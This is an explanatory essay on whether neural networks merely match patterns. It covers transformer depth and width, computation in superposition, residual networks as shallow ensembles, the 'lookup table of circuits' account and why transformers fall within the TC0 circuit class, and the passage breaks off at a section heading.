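# Parallel pattern matching and sequential reasoning in neural networks, and what they mean for generalisation

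## What does it mean to say that neural networks only match patterns?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many small, similar units. Such networks now recognise faces, translate, write software and prove theorems, but people disagree about what kind of computation makes this possible. One view is that a network checks many simple patterns at once and adds up the results, and does little reasoning in which each step depends on the last. If so, it should do well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on cases that need a long chain of dependent steps. The competing view is that training also produces general procedures, internal models of the subject matter and computation in several stages.

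The disagreement predates current neural networks. Golden's *Are connectionist models just statistical pattern classifiers?* (1990) contains the question in its title. "Connectionist" was then the usual word for models built from neuron-like units.

### Neurons, layers and the transformer

A unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function:

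$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s the weights and $b$ a constant offset. A common choice of $f$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The output is high when the inputs line up with the weights, so even a single neuron is a small pattern detector. For memory, this means that the activity of the units holds information only briefly and the connections between them hold whatever the system has learned, as the psychologist David Rumelhart explained in *The Architecture of Mind*.

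Neurons are arranged in layers, and all the neurons in a layer work at the same time on the previous layer's output. Width is how much a network computes in parallel within a layer, and depth is the number of layers that must run one after another.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error as a single number, the loss $L$, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that number. Then it moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

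$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. This is gradient descent. For a language model the example is a stretch of text, and the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the word that really came next. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up with. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the loss, and researchers have to find out afterwards what sort of computation the weights carry out.

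Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In "the cat chased the mouse because it was hungry", for example, attention can bring information about "cat" to "it". The feed-forward block is a small, ordinary neural network that processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A late layer can therefore use what an early layer added, and many layers can each contribute a little to the same answer.

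A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. GPT-3, for example, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers with two blocks each, so a forward pass goes through 192 blocks in sequence. Each feed-forward block has 49,152 neurons, which work in parallel at every position in the text. A longer prompt has more positions and so requires more parallel work, but the number of layers stays the same.

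### Work that helpers can share and work that they cannot

Addressing a hundred wedding invitations is parallel work, and ten people will finish it in about a tenth of the time. A treasure hunt with a hundred clues, where each clue gives the location of the next, is serial. Ten hunters finish no sooner than one, because nobody can look for clue 58 before reading clue 57. Most jobs are a mixture. If a fraction $s$ of a job is serial and $p$ workers share the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

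$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/p}$$

which never exceeds $1/s$. This is Amdahl's law. A job that is one-tenth serial can go at most ten times faster, however many workers turn up.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning, planning and simulation need more steps that depend on one another, not only more processors. It uses Sudoku to show the difference. The player must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit once. In an easy puzzle, many blanks follow directly from the printed digits, so several people could fill them in independently. In a hard puzzle, the player can settle one blank only after settling another, which itself depends on a third. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the batch. Liu and colleagues complain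 that the scaling literature usually reports computation as a single number, which does not show how much of it must be done in sequence.

In principle, a machine can always replace depth with width by trying every possibility at once. A Sudoku with fifty blanks has $9^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible fillings, and a machine with that many processors could check them all in a few steps, but nobody can build one. In a web companion to the paper, Liu and colleagues call this kind of workaround theoretical because the width it needs is typically exponential.

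People can also easily mistake a parallel problem for a serial one. The companion gives the example of a ball bouncing around in a box. One could follow it bounce by bounce, but a formula gives its position after any length of time directly. With five balls there is no such formula. Each collision depends on where earlier collisions sent the balls, so the collisions have to be calculated in order. Much of machine learning consists of finding formulas like the one for a single ball, as Liu and colleagues concede. The way a person would work through a task is therefore a poor guide to how many dependent steps the task requires.

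### The hundred-step rule

The idea that intelligence might come mostly from width began as an argument about brains, made in 1982 by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues restated it in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to perform a basic computation, and at five milliseconds a step, half a second leaves room for a hundred steps in a row. The best artificial intelligence programs of the day needed millions of steps for the same tasks and did them less well. The brain must therefore do most of the computation in parallel.

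Feldman and colleagues also showed what such parallel work might look like, with the sentence "Bob threw a ball for charity". In their model every word activates units for all its meanings at once. "Ball" activates both the sphere and the dance, and units for incompatible meanings suppress each other. After "Bob threw a ball", the sphere and the sense of "threw" that means propelling something support each other and win. The words "for charity" then strengthen the dance, which weakens the sphere, which leaves "propel" without a suitable object, and the whole network tips over into the other reading. No unit works through the possibilities one by one. (The researchers built this network by hand, and its units go through several rounds of mutual adjustment, which a transformer's do not within a single forward pass.)

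Width is limited too, because a brain doesn't have enough neurons to keep a detector for everything. It has about $10^{11}$ neurons, and about a million fibres come in from each eye. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) points out that a separate neuron for every possible line between two points on the retina would take $(10^6)^2 = 10^{12}$ neurons, ten times as many as the brain has.

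The rule reached a wider public through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cached Thoughts* (2007), an essay about human habits of mind. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine programming a hundred billion processors that each run at 100 steps a second. The programmer would rely heavily on caching, which means storing earlier results and looking them up instead of computing them again. Yudkowsky guesses from this timing that most human thinking consists of such lookups, but he does not measure how much of it does. He gives the example of a man who tried to remove his chimney by a method that a neighbour had once mentioned in passing, a bad idea that the man had never examined. People now make much the same complaint about language models.

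The rule is too loose to pick out the right account of a mental process, but it does exclude some wrong ones. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that nobody knows whether the firing of a neuron is the right thing to count as a step, in which case the constraint "excludes nothing". They are partly right, since describing any process in finer or coarser terms changes the number of steps. But Chater and Oaksford give a counterexample. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in less than a second. They can't be doing it by repeatedly taking 1 from the second number and adding it to the first until the second reaches zero, because that would take a million steps, and no plausible way of counting what neurons do would fit a million steps into a second.

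Feldman's rule also applies only to quick responses, since he states it for simple behaviours and simple tasks. Somebody who spends a minute multiplying two large numbers on paper has time for roughly twelve thousand steps of five milliseconds, and can store the intermediate results on the paper. Even some fast tasks look serial. When people search a display for a target, or compare an item with a list in memory, they take longer with each additional item. Shedden and Schneider start from this finding in *Connectionist Simulation of Attention and Vector Comparison* and ask why so much human processing appears serial if the hardware is parallel. They add that the timing alone does not show whether the comparisons happen one at a time.

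The number of sequential steps is much easier to establish for a transformer than for a brain. The published design or the code gives the number of layers, and within a forward pass no signal goes back to an earlier layer, whereas a brain is full of loops. GPT-3's 96 layers are close to Feldman's hundred steps only by coincidence. A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back is like a person with a pencil. A fixed number of layers always produces the next token, as Liu and colleagues put it, but the number of steps behind a whole sentence grows with its length.

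### Three separate claims

Someone who says that neural networks only match patterns may mean any of three things.

The *depth claim* is that one forward pass can take only a limited number of dependent steps. This claim is about the architecture, so its truth doesn't depend on training. The *mechanism claim* is that training mostly produces a large collection of shallow heuristics, small rules that each detect one pattern in the input and push the output one way. Versions of this claim describe the collection as a lookup table of circuits or, for arithmetic, a bag of heuristics. The *generalisation claim* is that networks therefore fail on cases that are rare in training or need many dependent steps.

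The main problem is the inference from the mechanism claim to the generalisation claim. A network can check whether a string of twenty letters reads the same backwards using ten small rules that run at once. One rule compares the first letter with the last, another compares the second with the second-last, and so on to the middle. Each pushes the answer strongly towards "no" if its two letters differ. This network contains only shallow detectors, so the mechanism claim is true of it. But the generalisation claim is false, because the network gives the right answer for all $26^{20}$ (about $2 \times 10^{28}$) possible strings, almost none of which can have been in its training data.

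A network that adds numbers digit by digit, using a single procedure and no heuristics, may still fail on long sums because it runs out of layers before it reaches the last digit. The depth claim then explains the failure, and the mechanism claim is wrong. The network has this limit even if nobody gives it a sum long enough to reveal it.

A network without a depth limit can also learn heuristics. A recurrent network feeds its own state back into itself, so it can run for as many steps as the problem requires, but it could still learn shallow rules in training. Liu and colleagues caution that any model whose running time can grow with the problem has the potential for serial computation but may not use it. Finally, a network trained only on daytime photographs may fail at night for lack of data, whatever its depth and whatever rules it has learned.

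One argument connects the claim about depth to the claim about generalisation. According to Liu and colleagues, a shallow network can solve a serial problem only with exponentially many weights, and fitting those weights takes exponentially many examples. Real training sets are far smaller than that, so the network covers the cases it has seen and little beyond them. This is a plausible cause of poor generalisation, but it is conjecture that it explains the failures researchers actually observe, because many of those failures may have nothing to do with depth. Liu and colleagues also limit their argument to the hardest cases of a problem. A parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer to be useful.

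The claims also need different evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Depth claim | A network of fixed depth and affordable width that solves, in one forward pass, ever longer cases of a problem with no known parallel method | A correct answer to a problem that only looks long, or one that the model reached by writing out its steps |
| Mechanism claim | A compact procedure inside the network that accounts for its answers in general, so that disabling part of the procedure damages all kinds of cases | A high test score |
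| Generalisation claim | Success on cases that researchers can show to be unlike the training data, including cases with longer chains of dependent steps | Success on new cases that closely resemble old ones |

The claim about depth is the hardest to dispute because it follows from how the network works. Its practical importance is less certain because it depends on the belief that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time have no efficient parallel solution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this. If the belief were false, the limit on steps would still exist but would be much less of an obstacle.

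The mechanism claim includes the word "mostly", so it is a matter of degree. Liu and colleagues interpret recent work on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, as a sign that language models learn both shallow heuristics and deeper, more general algorithms from their initial training on text. On this interpretation, a model falls back on the heuristics when it has too little computation available when answering. The experiments they interpret were other people's and measured behaviour. If the interpretation is right, the same model could look like a pattern matcher or a reasoner depending on how much computation the tester allows it.

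### The word "just"

People who call a language model "just" a pattern matcher usually mean that it recites what it has memorised, or that it has no model of the world and will fail on anything new. The standard objection is that they assume these conclusions without arguing for them. The label is a fair description of the parts, since neurons and attention do respond to patterns and models do memorise a good deal of text, but it doesn't establish what the parts can do together.

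Ordinary computers show why. A NAND gate takes two binary inputs and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. A single artificial neuron can do the same if both inputs have a weight of $-2$, the offset is $3$, and the neuron outputs 1 when the total is positive and 0 otherwise. With both inputs at 1 the total is $-1$, and in the other three cases it is positive. This neuron only picks out one pattern from four. But nine NAND gates make a circuit that adds two bits and a carry, and 32 of those circuits in a row, 288 gates in total, add any two 32-bit numbers. There are $2^{64}$ such pairs, around $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and the circuit adds all of them correctly without storing any sums. With more gates, one can build a complete computer. Rumelhart, a connectionist, granted that one could build a serial computer out of his units, although it would be far too slow to pass the hundred-step test.

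"It only matches patterns" can be true of every component of a neural network without telling us whether the whole network is a general algorithm. If Yudkowsky's guess is even roughly right, the same description fits people, who can do long division.

The objection establishes what a network could contain, but not what gradient descent will find. It also doesn't refute the depth claim. In the 32-bit adder, each position needs the carry from the one before, so a network that copied the design would need at least one layer for every position. Wider designs compute all the carries together in far fewer steps. A trained network might learn either design, or a loose collection of rules that gets most sums right, and we would have to look inside it to know which.

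## How can one network check thousands of patterns at once?

Every neuron in a feed-forward block of GPT-3 receives the same vector of 12,288 numbers, which represents one position in the text. Each neuron computes a weighted sum that measures how well the vector fits the pattern in its own 12,288 weights. All 49,152 neurons in the block do this at the same time.

Each neuron also has a set of output weights, another 12,288 numbers. The block multiplies them by the strength of the match and adds the result to the residual stream. The whole block computes

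$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i} f(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is the pattern of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its response. One neuron might become active when the current word is "Michael" and the text is about basketball, and its response would then make "Jordan" more likely as the next word. Another might combine "Michael" with swimming and favour "Phelps".

Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy proposed this reading of the formula in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They called the patterns keys and the responses values, and found that many keys matched recognisable patterns in the training text. These were mostly surface patterns in the lower layers and patterns of meaning in the upper ones. A feed-forward block returns a blend of all its entries, weighted by how well each one fits, rather than the single exact match an ordinary dictionary would return. GPT-3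 has about 4.7 million such entries across its 96 layers, and they take up about 116 billion of its 175 billion weights.

The residual stream adds the responses together. After the last layer, the network scores each possible next token $j$ by comparing the stream with a direction $u_j$ for that token. Apart from a rescaling step, the score is

$$u_j \cdot x_{\text{final}} = u_j \cdot x_0 + \sum_{l} u_j \cdot \Delta_l$$

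where $x_0$ is the vector that entered the first layer and $\Delta_l$ is what block $l$ added. Hundreds of weak matches can therefore outweigh a strong one. But the formula doesn't make the blocks independent, because a block in layer 50 tests its patterns against everything that the earlier layers have added.

Some designers now build the lookup into the model explicitly. *L3* (2026) describes a layer that stores a set of learned vectors for each token in the vocabulary and uses the context to combine them. Models with these layers, tested at up to 2.6 billion active parameters, outperformed ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. Language models evidently benefit from a lot of plain storage, though they still have to compute the context used to combine the stored vectors.

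### More features than neurons

If every pattern needed its own neuron, a layer could detect at most 49,152 patterns. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that the network represents each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction in the space of neuron activity. On this account, each feature involves many neurons, each of which also takes part in many other features.

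A space of 12,288 dimensions has room for only 12,288 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random overlap by about $1/\sqrt{12{,}288}$, or 0.009, where 1 means identical. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activity extends in that feature's direction. The result is about 1 if the feature is present, plus a little interference from every other feature present. These small amounts are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel. With 100 other features present, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.009 = 0.09$, and the reading is still clear. With 12,000 present, it would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features occur in any one input.

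### Every pair of a thousand features

The network has to combine features as well as store them. "Michael" and basketball together require a response that neither requires alone, so the network must compute the AND of the two features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Much of what we call memorising facts may consist of computing very many ANDs.

A set of 1,000 yes/no features has $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ pairs. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair exactly as $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. But with one neuron per pair, checking every pair takes 499,500 neurons, about ten times as many as a GPT-3 block has.

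*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) gives a method that needs fewer neurons and works if few features are present at a time. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and has an offset of $-1$, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are present. Many pairs share each neuron. To check whether features A and B are both present, the next layer averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

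Suppose there are 2,000 neurons, each connected to a random fifth of the features. Any two features then share about $2{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 80$ neurons. If exactly three of the thousand features are present, the average readings are as follows.

| Pair | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both features present | 1 | 1.2 |
| One present | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neither present | 0 | 0.11 |

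A cutoff at 0.8 gives the right answer for almost every pair, with 250 times fewer neurons than pairs. The errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.11 come from the other features that are present. When A is present and B is absent, a neuron connected to both should output 0, but it outputs 1 if it is also connected to one of the other two features. Averaging over 80 neurons makes this error predictable but doesn't remove it. With twenty features present, the average reading is 4.6 for a pair that is fully present and 3.8 for a pair that is half present. Chance variation between neurons makes the two ranges overlap, so the method gives hundreds of false positives.

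Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of features present, a layer can keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with a number of neurons that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the total number of features. This assumes that each input feature has its own dimension. If the inputs are already in superposition, the layer needs about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their construction for a deep network that imitates a Boolean circuit with many layers of $m$ gates each needs a width of about $m^{2/3}$.

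However, the proof of the first result requires about $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. For $m = 1{,}000$, that is over five million even with $\varepsilon = 1$, more than using one neuron per pair. The proof describes what happens as networks become very large, and small designs like the one above do better than it guarantees. Hänni and colleagues also assume that features are either present or absent, and they leave open whether most features in real networks are sparse.

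A network can check for some patterns before any training. Hänni and colleagues showed that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, the next layer can read off the AND of any pair of features. Gradient descent therefore starts with many combinations to select from. The result also means that detecting a combination of features in a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it.

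It is less clear which solutions training finds. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the same all-pairs task with a limited number of neurons. In the solution it learned, every neuron contributes to every output, whereas the theoretical solutions use random subsets of neurons. The learned solution was also more efficient than the theoretical ones when the inputs were not very sparse.

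### Weights set the limit

The design with 2,000 neurons saves neurons but not weights. If the next layer needs all 499,500 answers, it must average about 80 neurons for each, which takes about 40 million weights. A design with one neuron per pair uses two input weights for each AND, or about a million in total. Hänni and colleagues do not count the weights needed to read off the answers in their single-layer results.

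Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, do count them, and they also require the inputs, the neurons and the outputs all to be in superposition. Their lower bound rests on a counting argument. Suppose that the same architecture, with different weights, must be able to compute any list of $m'$ ANDs that somebody might choose. For each place on the list there are $\binom{m}{2}$ possible pairs, so there are $\binom{m}{2}^{m'}$ possible lists. Different lists need different weights, and so the weights must contain at least

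$$m' \log_2 \binom{m}{2}$$

bits of information. For 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 features this is about 9.5 million bits. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so it needs at least about $\sqrt{9.5 \text{ million}} \approx 3{,}100$ neurons, up to a constant factor that depends on the precision of the weights and the number of layers. In general the network needs on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons and $m' \log m'$ parameters. Allowing some wrong answers doesn't change this, and neither does a different kind of neuron, because the argument only concerns how much the weights have to specify.

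Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound. It uses on the order of $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$ neurons and makes no errors, provided that only a fixed number of features are present at once. For most inputs, it sends each feature to small groups of neurons. Each group belongs to a particular output and overlaps with the groups of other outputs. They report that they later found this arrangement in networks trained by gradient descent. That finding is in some tension with the fully dense solution in *Compressed Computation*.

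Computing features thus takes far more neurons than storing them. A network may need only about $\log m'$ neurons to merely represent $m'$ sparse features, so the number it can represent grows exponentially with its width. The number it can compute grows roughly with the square of the width. Doubling the width allows almost four times as many computed features but also requires about four times as many weights. Researchers at Anthropic have identified about twelve million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and think the true number is probably orders of magnitude higher. Leaving constants aside, a layer that computed twelve million features would need about 17,000 neurons.

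### Noise from one layer to the next

A single AND is hardly a circuit. Most useful computations take several layers, and here a second kind of noise appears. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, analyses a large network with $D$ neurons per layer that contains $T$ small circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, of which only $z$ are active on any input. (The post corrects an earlier one by the same group, whose construction turned out to fail because the errors grew too fast over several layers.)

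In the first layer, the active circuits share some neurons with inactive ones, so a little of their signal leaks into circuits that should be at zero. The inactive circuits still have their weights, though, and in the second layer they pass some of this leaked signal back to the active circuits as noise. There may be thousands of inactive circuits for each active one, so from the second layer on this becomes the largest source of error. Its typical size is about

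$$\sqrt{\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}$$

and it accumulates with further layers. To keep it small even in bad cases, the number of circuits can't be much more than $D^2/(z^2 d^2)$, ignoring logarithms. In a network 10,000 neurons wide, for example, there is room for 1,000 separate circuits of width ten. Superposition raises this to about 40,000 if five are active at a time. Since each circuit has $d^2$ weights per layer and the large network has $D^2$, the total number of weights in the circuits can't exceed the number in the network.

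Even this requires the network to keep removing noise. In the construction, the inputs to each neuron in an inactive circuit sum to less than zero, so the neuron outputs exactly zero unless leaked signal pushes the sum above zero. Hänni and colleagues add an error-correcting layer after each layer of logic, which halves the number of dependent steps a network of a given depth can take.

The noise may also explain why *Compressed Computation* found such a dense solution. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes preliminary experiments in which toy networks with one layer of computation learned to restrict each circuit to a few neurons only when noise was added to their inputs to imitate conditions deeper in a network. If the results hold up, researchers who study superposition only in single-layer networks will get a misleading idea of what large networks look like.

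### Many short routes through a deep network

All of this is about what a network could do with its width. People who think that trained networks really do work this way often cite an experiment on image recognition. Residual networks, from which transformers took the idea of a residual stream, also add each block's output to a running total. With two blocks the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

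In a residual network with two blocks, a signal can skip both, go through either one, or go through both, which makes four routes. Each further block doubles the number. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a network with 54 blocks and 110 layers to sort small photographs into ten categories. That network has $2^{54}$ routes, or about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$.

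Veit and colleagues then deleted blocks from the trained residual network. In VGG, an older design without a running total, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In the residual network, removing one block usually made no noticeable difference, though removing one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect. The error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks, reaching about 20% with ten missing, compared with 6% for the intact network and 90% for guessing. It also rose gradually when they shuffled the order of the blocks. They conclude that the routes through the network behave like an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separate models.

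Veit and colleagues also asked which routes training depends on. In a network where a signal can either enter or skip each of 54 blocks, over 95% of the routes go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, shrinks rapidly with every block it passes through. When they multiplied the number of routes of each length by the gradient each carries, almost all of the total came from routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which are 0.45% of all routes. To check this, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks switched on for each batch of images, which excluded the long routes. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% with normal training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

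Short routes also explain why the network kept working after the deletions. Removing ten blocks at random leaves intact about a third of the routes that go through five blocks, but only about one in 3,000 of those that go through 27.

Other researchers found that width could replace much of the depth. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block. Its error on the same photographs was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still necessary. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes a similar result for Wide Residual Networks, where a much wider and shallower network outperformed a very deep and thin one and took fewer resources to train.

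These experiments support the idea that very deep image networks do much of their work in parallel, but the $2^{54}$ routes are not separate models. They all reuse the same 54 blocks, which have only 1.7 million parameters in total and so can't store $10^{16}$ unrelated patterns. The routes also interact, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble. In the formula for two blocks, the second block receives the sum of $y_0$ and $f_1(y_0)$, and because $f_2$ is not linear, we can't split its output into one part for each route.

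A route through 17 blocks is 34 layers long, which is "relatively shallow" compared with 110 layers but deeper than most networks were before residual connections. The gradient measurements describe how the network learned, but the finished network uses all its blocks. People recognise photographs within Feldman's hundred steps, so the task may not need a long chain of reasoning. Language models might use their depth differently, although *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) suggests that they underuse the second half of their layers.

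### A lookup table of circuits

By 2026 some participants in online discussions of AI safety had combined these ideas into a general account of language models. On this account, a language model resembles a giant lookup table whose entries are small, shallow circuits. The network computes these circuits in superposition, and their number grows faster than the network's width. The circuits correct errors and can use one another's outputs. The account appeals partly because it would explain how language models can be so capable without pursuing goals as relentlessly as some people had expected of capable AI.

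A literal lookup table would be too large to store. Covering every combination of just 300 yes/no inputs would take $2^{300}$ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A table of circuits can be much smaller because each entry tests for a few features, ignores the rest, and so applies to an enormous number of inputs, including ones nobody has seen before.

To estimate how shallow the circuits have to be, the model's supporters count the steps in a forward pass of GPT-3. Computers can add 12,288 numbers in 14 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. A matrix multiplication consists of many such sums done side by side, so it also takes about 14 steps. They count five matrix multiplications in each layer and one softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into proportions. If the softmax also takes about 14 steps, each layer takes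 about 84 steps and all 96 layers take about 8,000.

A more careful count for other models gives a similar figure. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count one step for each operation that combines two numbers, such as an addition, and one for each function of a single number. The depth is the longest chain of such steps from input to output. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and the neuron's function $f$. The second takes four, because it must also add up four products, which takes two rounds of addition. The output takes three, for a total of nine. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the same method gives at most 11,662 steps at the longest input the model accepts, and for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, at most 4,490.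 These are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing.

GPT-3's computation is shallower than a count of eight or eleven thousand steps suggests. Most of those steps are rounds of addition inside long sums, and a single pattern test takes 14 such rounds. GPT-3 can perform only 96 rounds of feed-forward pattern tests one after another, with attention in between. As with the hundred-step rule, the step count depends heavily on what one counts as a step. Width hardly affects it, since doubling the width of a layer adds just one round to each sum.

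The model also implies that whatever selects the right circuits for an input must itself be shallow. Some evidence for this comes from a comment on *Rotations in superposition*, a post about the theory of superposed circuits. The comment cites work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that indicate whether a language model recognises a person or thing and that control whether it looks up facts about them. According to the comment, the recognition circuit in GPT-2 Small is a single neuron in the first layer. Supporters also say that language models tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failed attempt to devise a new strategy. This is an impression from watching language models, and other explanations would fit it equally well.

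### How many circuits fit, and what they can do together

One supporter guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, though he calls this extremely speculative. The capacity results show that this limit is much too high if the circuits are independent. A quadrillion circuits would have only a thousandth of a parameter each. A circuit ten neurons wide has 100 weights per layer, so a trillion parameters could specify at most about ten billion single-layer circuits, and fewer deeper ones.

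In theory, a network can come close to this limit. *Block structured computation in superposition* shows how to fit $D^2/d^2$ circuits of width $d$ into a network only slightly wider than $D$, with two extra layers. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$, a network of 1,107 neurons per layer holds 10,000 circuits, compared with only 110 if each circuit had its own neurons. This uses nearly all the weights. The number of circuits can therefore grow faster than the width, as the lookup-table model assumes, but not faster than the number of weights, so a bigger table needs proportionally more weights.

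Circuits that share parts or use one another's outputs are harder to count. *Circuits in Superposition 2* cautions that its limit may not carry over directly to them, because the weights must then also specify how the circuits interact. Counting every possible combination as a separate circuit can give a huge total, like the $2^{54}$ routes through 54 blocks, but it doesn't increase the information in the weights.

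Such combinations also weaken the conclusion many people want to draw from the model. Critics replied that circuits that use one another's outputs can, like logic gates, in principle carry out any program that fits within the network's depth. The feature that recognises a person and the circuit that retrieves facts about them already form a chain of two. If each short circuit uses two layers, a 96-layer network has room for 48 in sequence. The third or fourth could use an intermediate result that no pattern in the original text directly reveals.

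A language model could consist entirely of shallow circuits and still carry out a fairly deep computation in a single forward pass by chaining them. The capacity results don't show whether the circuits in a trained model mostly work in parallel or form chains.

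## What can a computation with a fixed number of steps not do?

A network with GPT-3's design can chain at most 96 rounds of pattern tests in a forward pass, however hard the question is. Long before transformers existed, computer scientists developed a theory of such limits for Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates that take in bits and output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. No signal goes back to an earlier gate, so depth measures how long the circuit takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive.

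A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each number of input bits $n$. Theorists study how the size and depth of these circuits grow with $n$. Size is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Problems are sorted into classes by the circuits that solve them.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
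| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | constant | polynomial |
| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates | constant | polynomial |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | proportional to $\log n$ | polynomial |
| TC | the same as TC0 | a fixed power of $\log n$ | polynomial |
| P | an ordinary computer instead of a circuit | no limit | running time polynomial |

A threshold gate outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, so it is a neuron with a yes-or-no output. Every class in the table includes the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, but nobody has proved that even P is larger than TC0.

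The encyclopedia entry *TC (complexity)* gives parity as a problem that lies in TC0 but outside AC0. Parity asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It looks serial, because a person would go along the string switching between "odd" and "even" at every 1. A threshold circuit needs two layers. The first has $n$ gates, and gate $T_k$ gives 1 if at least $k$ of the bits are 1. The output gate then computes

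$$T_1 - T_2 + T_3 - T_4 + \dots$$

With three 1s in the string, the first three gates are on and the sum is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. With four 1s, the sum is 0. The circuit has $n+1$ gates and only has to count the 1s, because the order of the bits doesn't affect the answer. Counting is so central to TC0 that *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) characterises the class with an axiom scheme for counting bits.

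### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce a transformer's forward pass. Their transformer has a fixed number of layers, and its numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits when the input has $n$ tokens. That is enough to count the tokens or give each one its own address. For 100,000 tokens, it is about 17 bits, close to the 16-bit numbers many real models use.

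Most operations in a layer, such as multiplying two numbers or applying the feed-forward block to one position, act on a few numbers at a time. If an operation takes in $c \log_2 n$ bits, those bits have only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible settings, so a circuit can use a separate AND gate to recognise each setting and OR gates to collect the answers. This lookup table may be very large, but its size is polynomial in $n$ and it is only a few gates deep.

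Attention also has to add up contributions from all $n$ positions, which together have far too many possible values for a table. But a circuit can use threshold gates to count, and can use those counts to add $n$ numbers at a depth that doesn't depend on $n$. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute each transformer layer, or any fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this limit comes from the parallelism that made transformers practical. In training, a transformer processes every position of a text at the same time, while a recurrent network has to go through them in order. They conjecture that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that plain feed-forward networks and linear state-space models, a family that competes with transformers on long texts,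 also stay within TC0 if their depth and precision are fixed and their width is polynomial.

### Five cups

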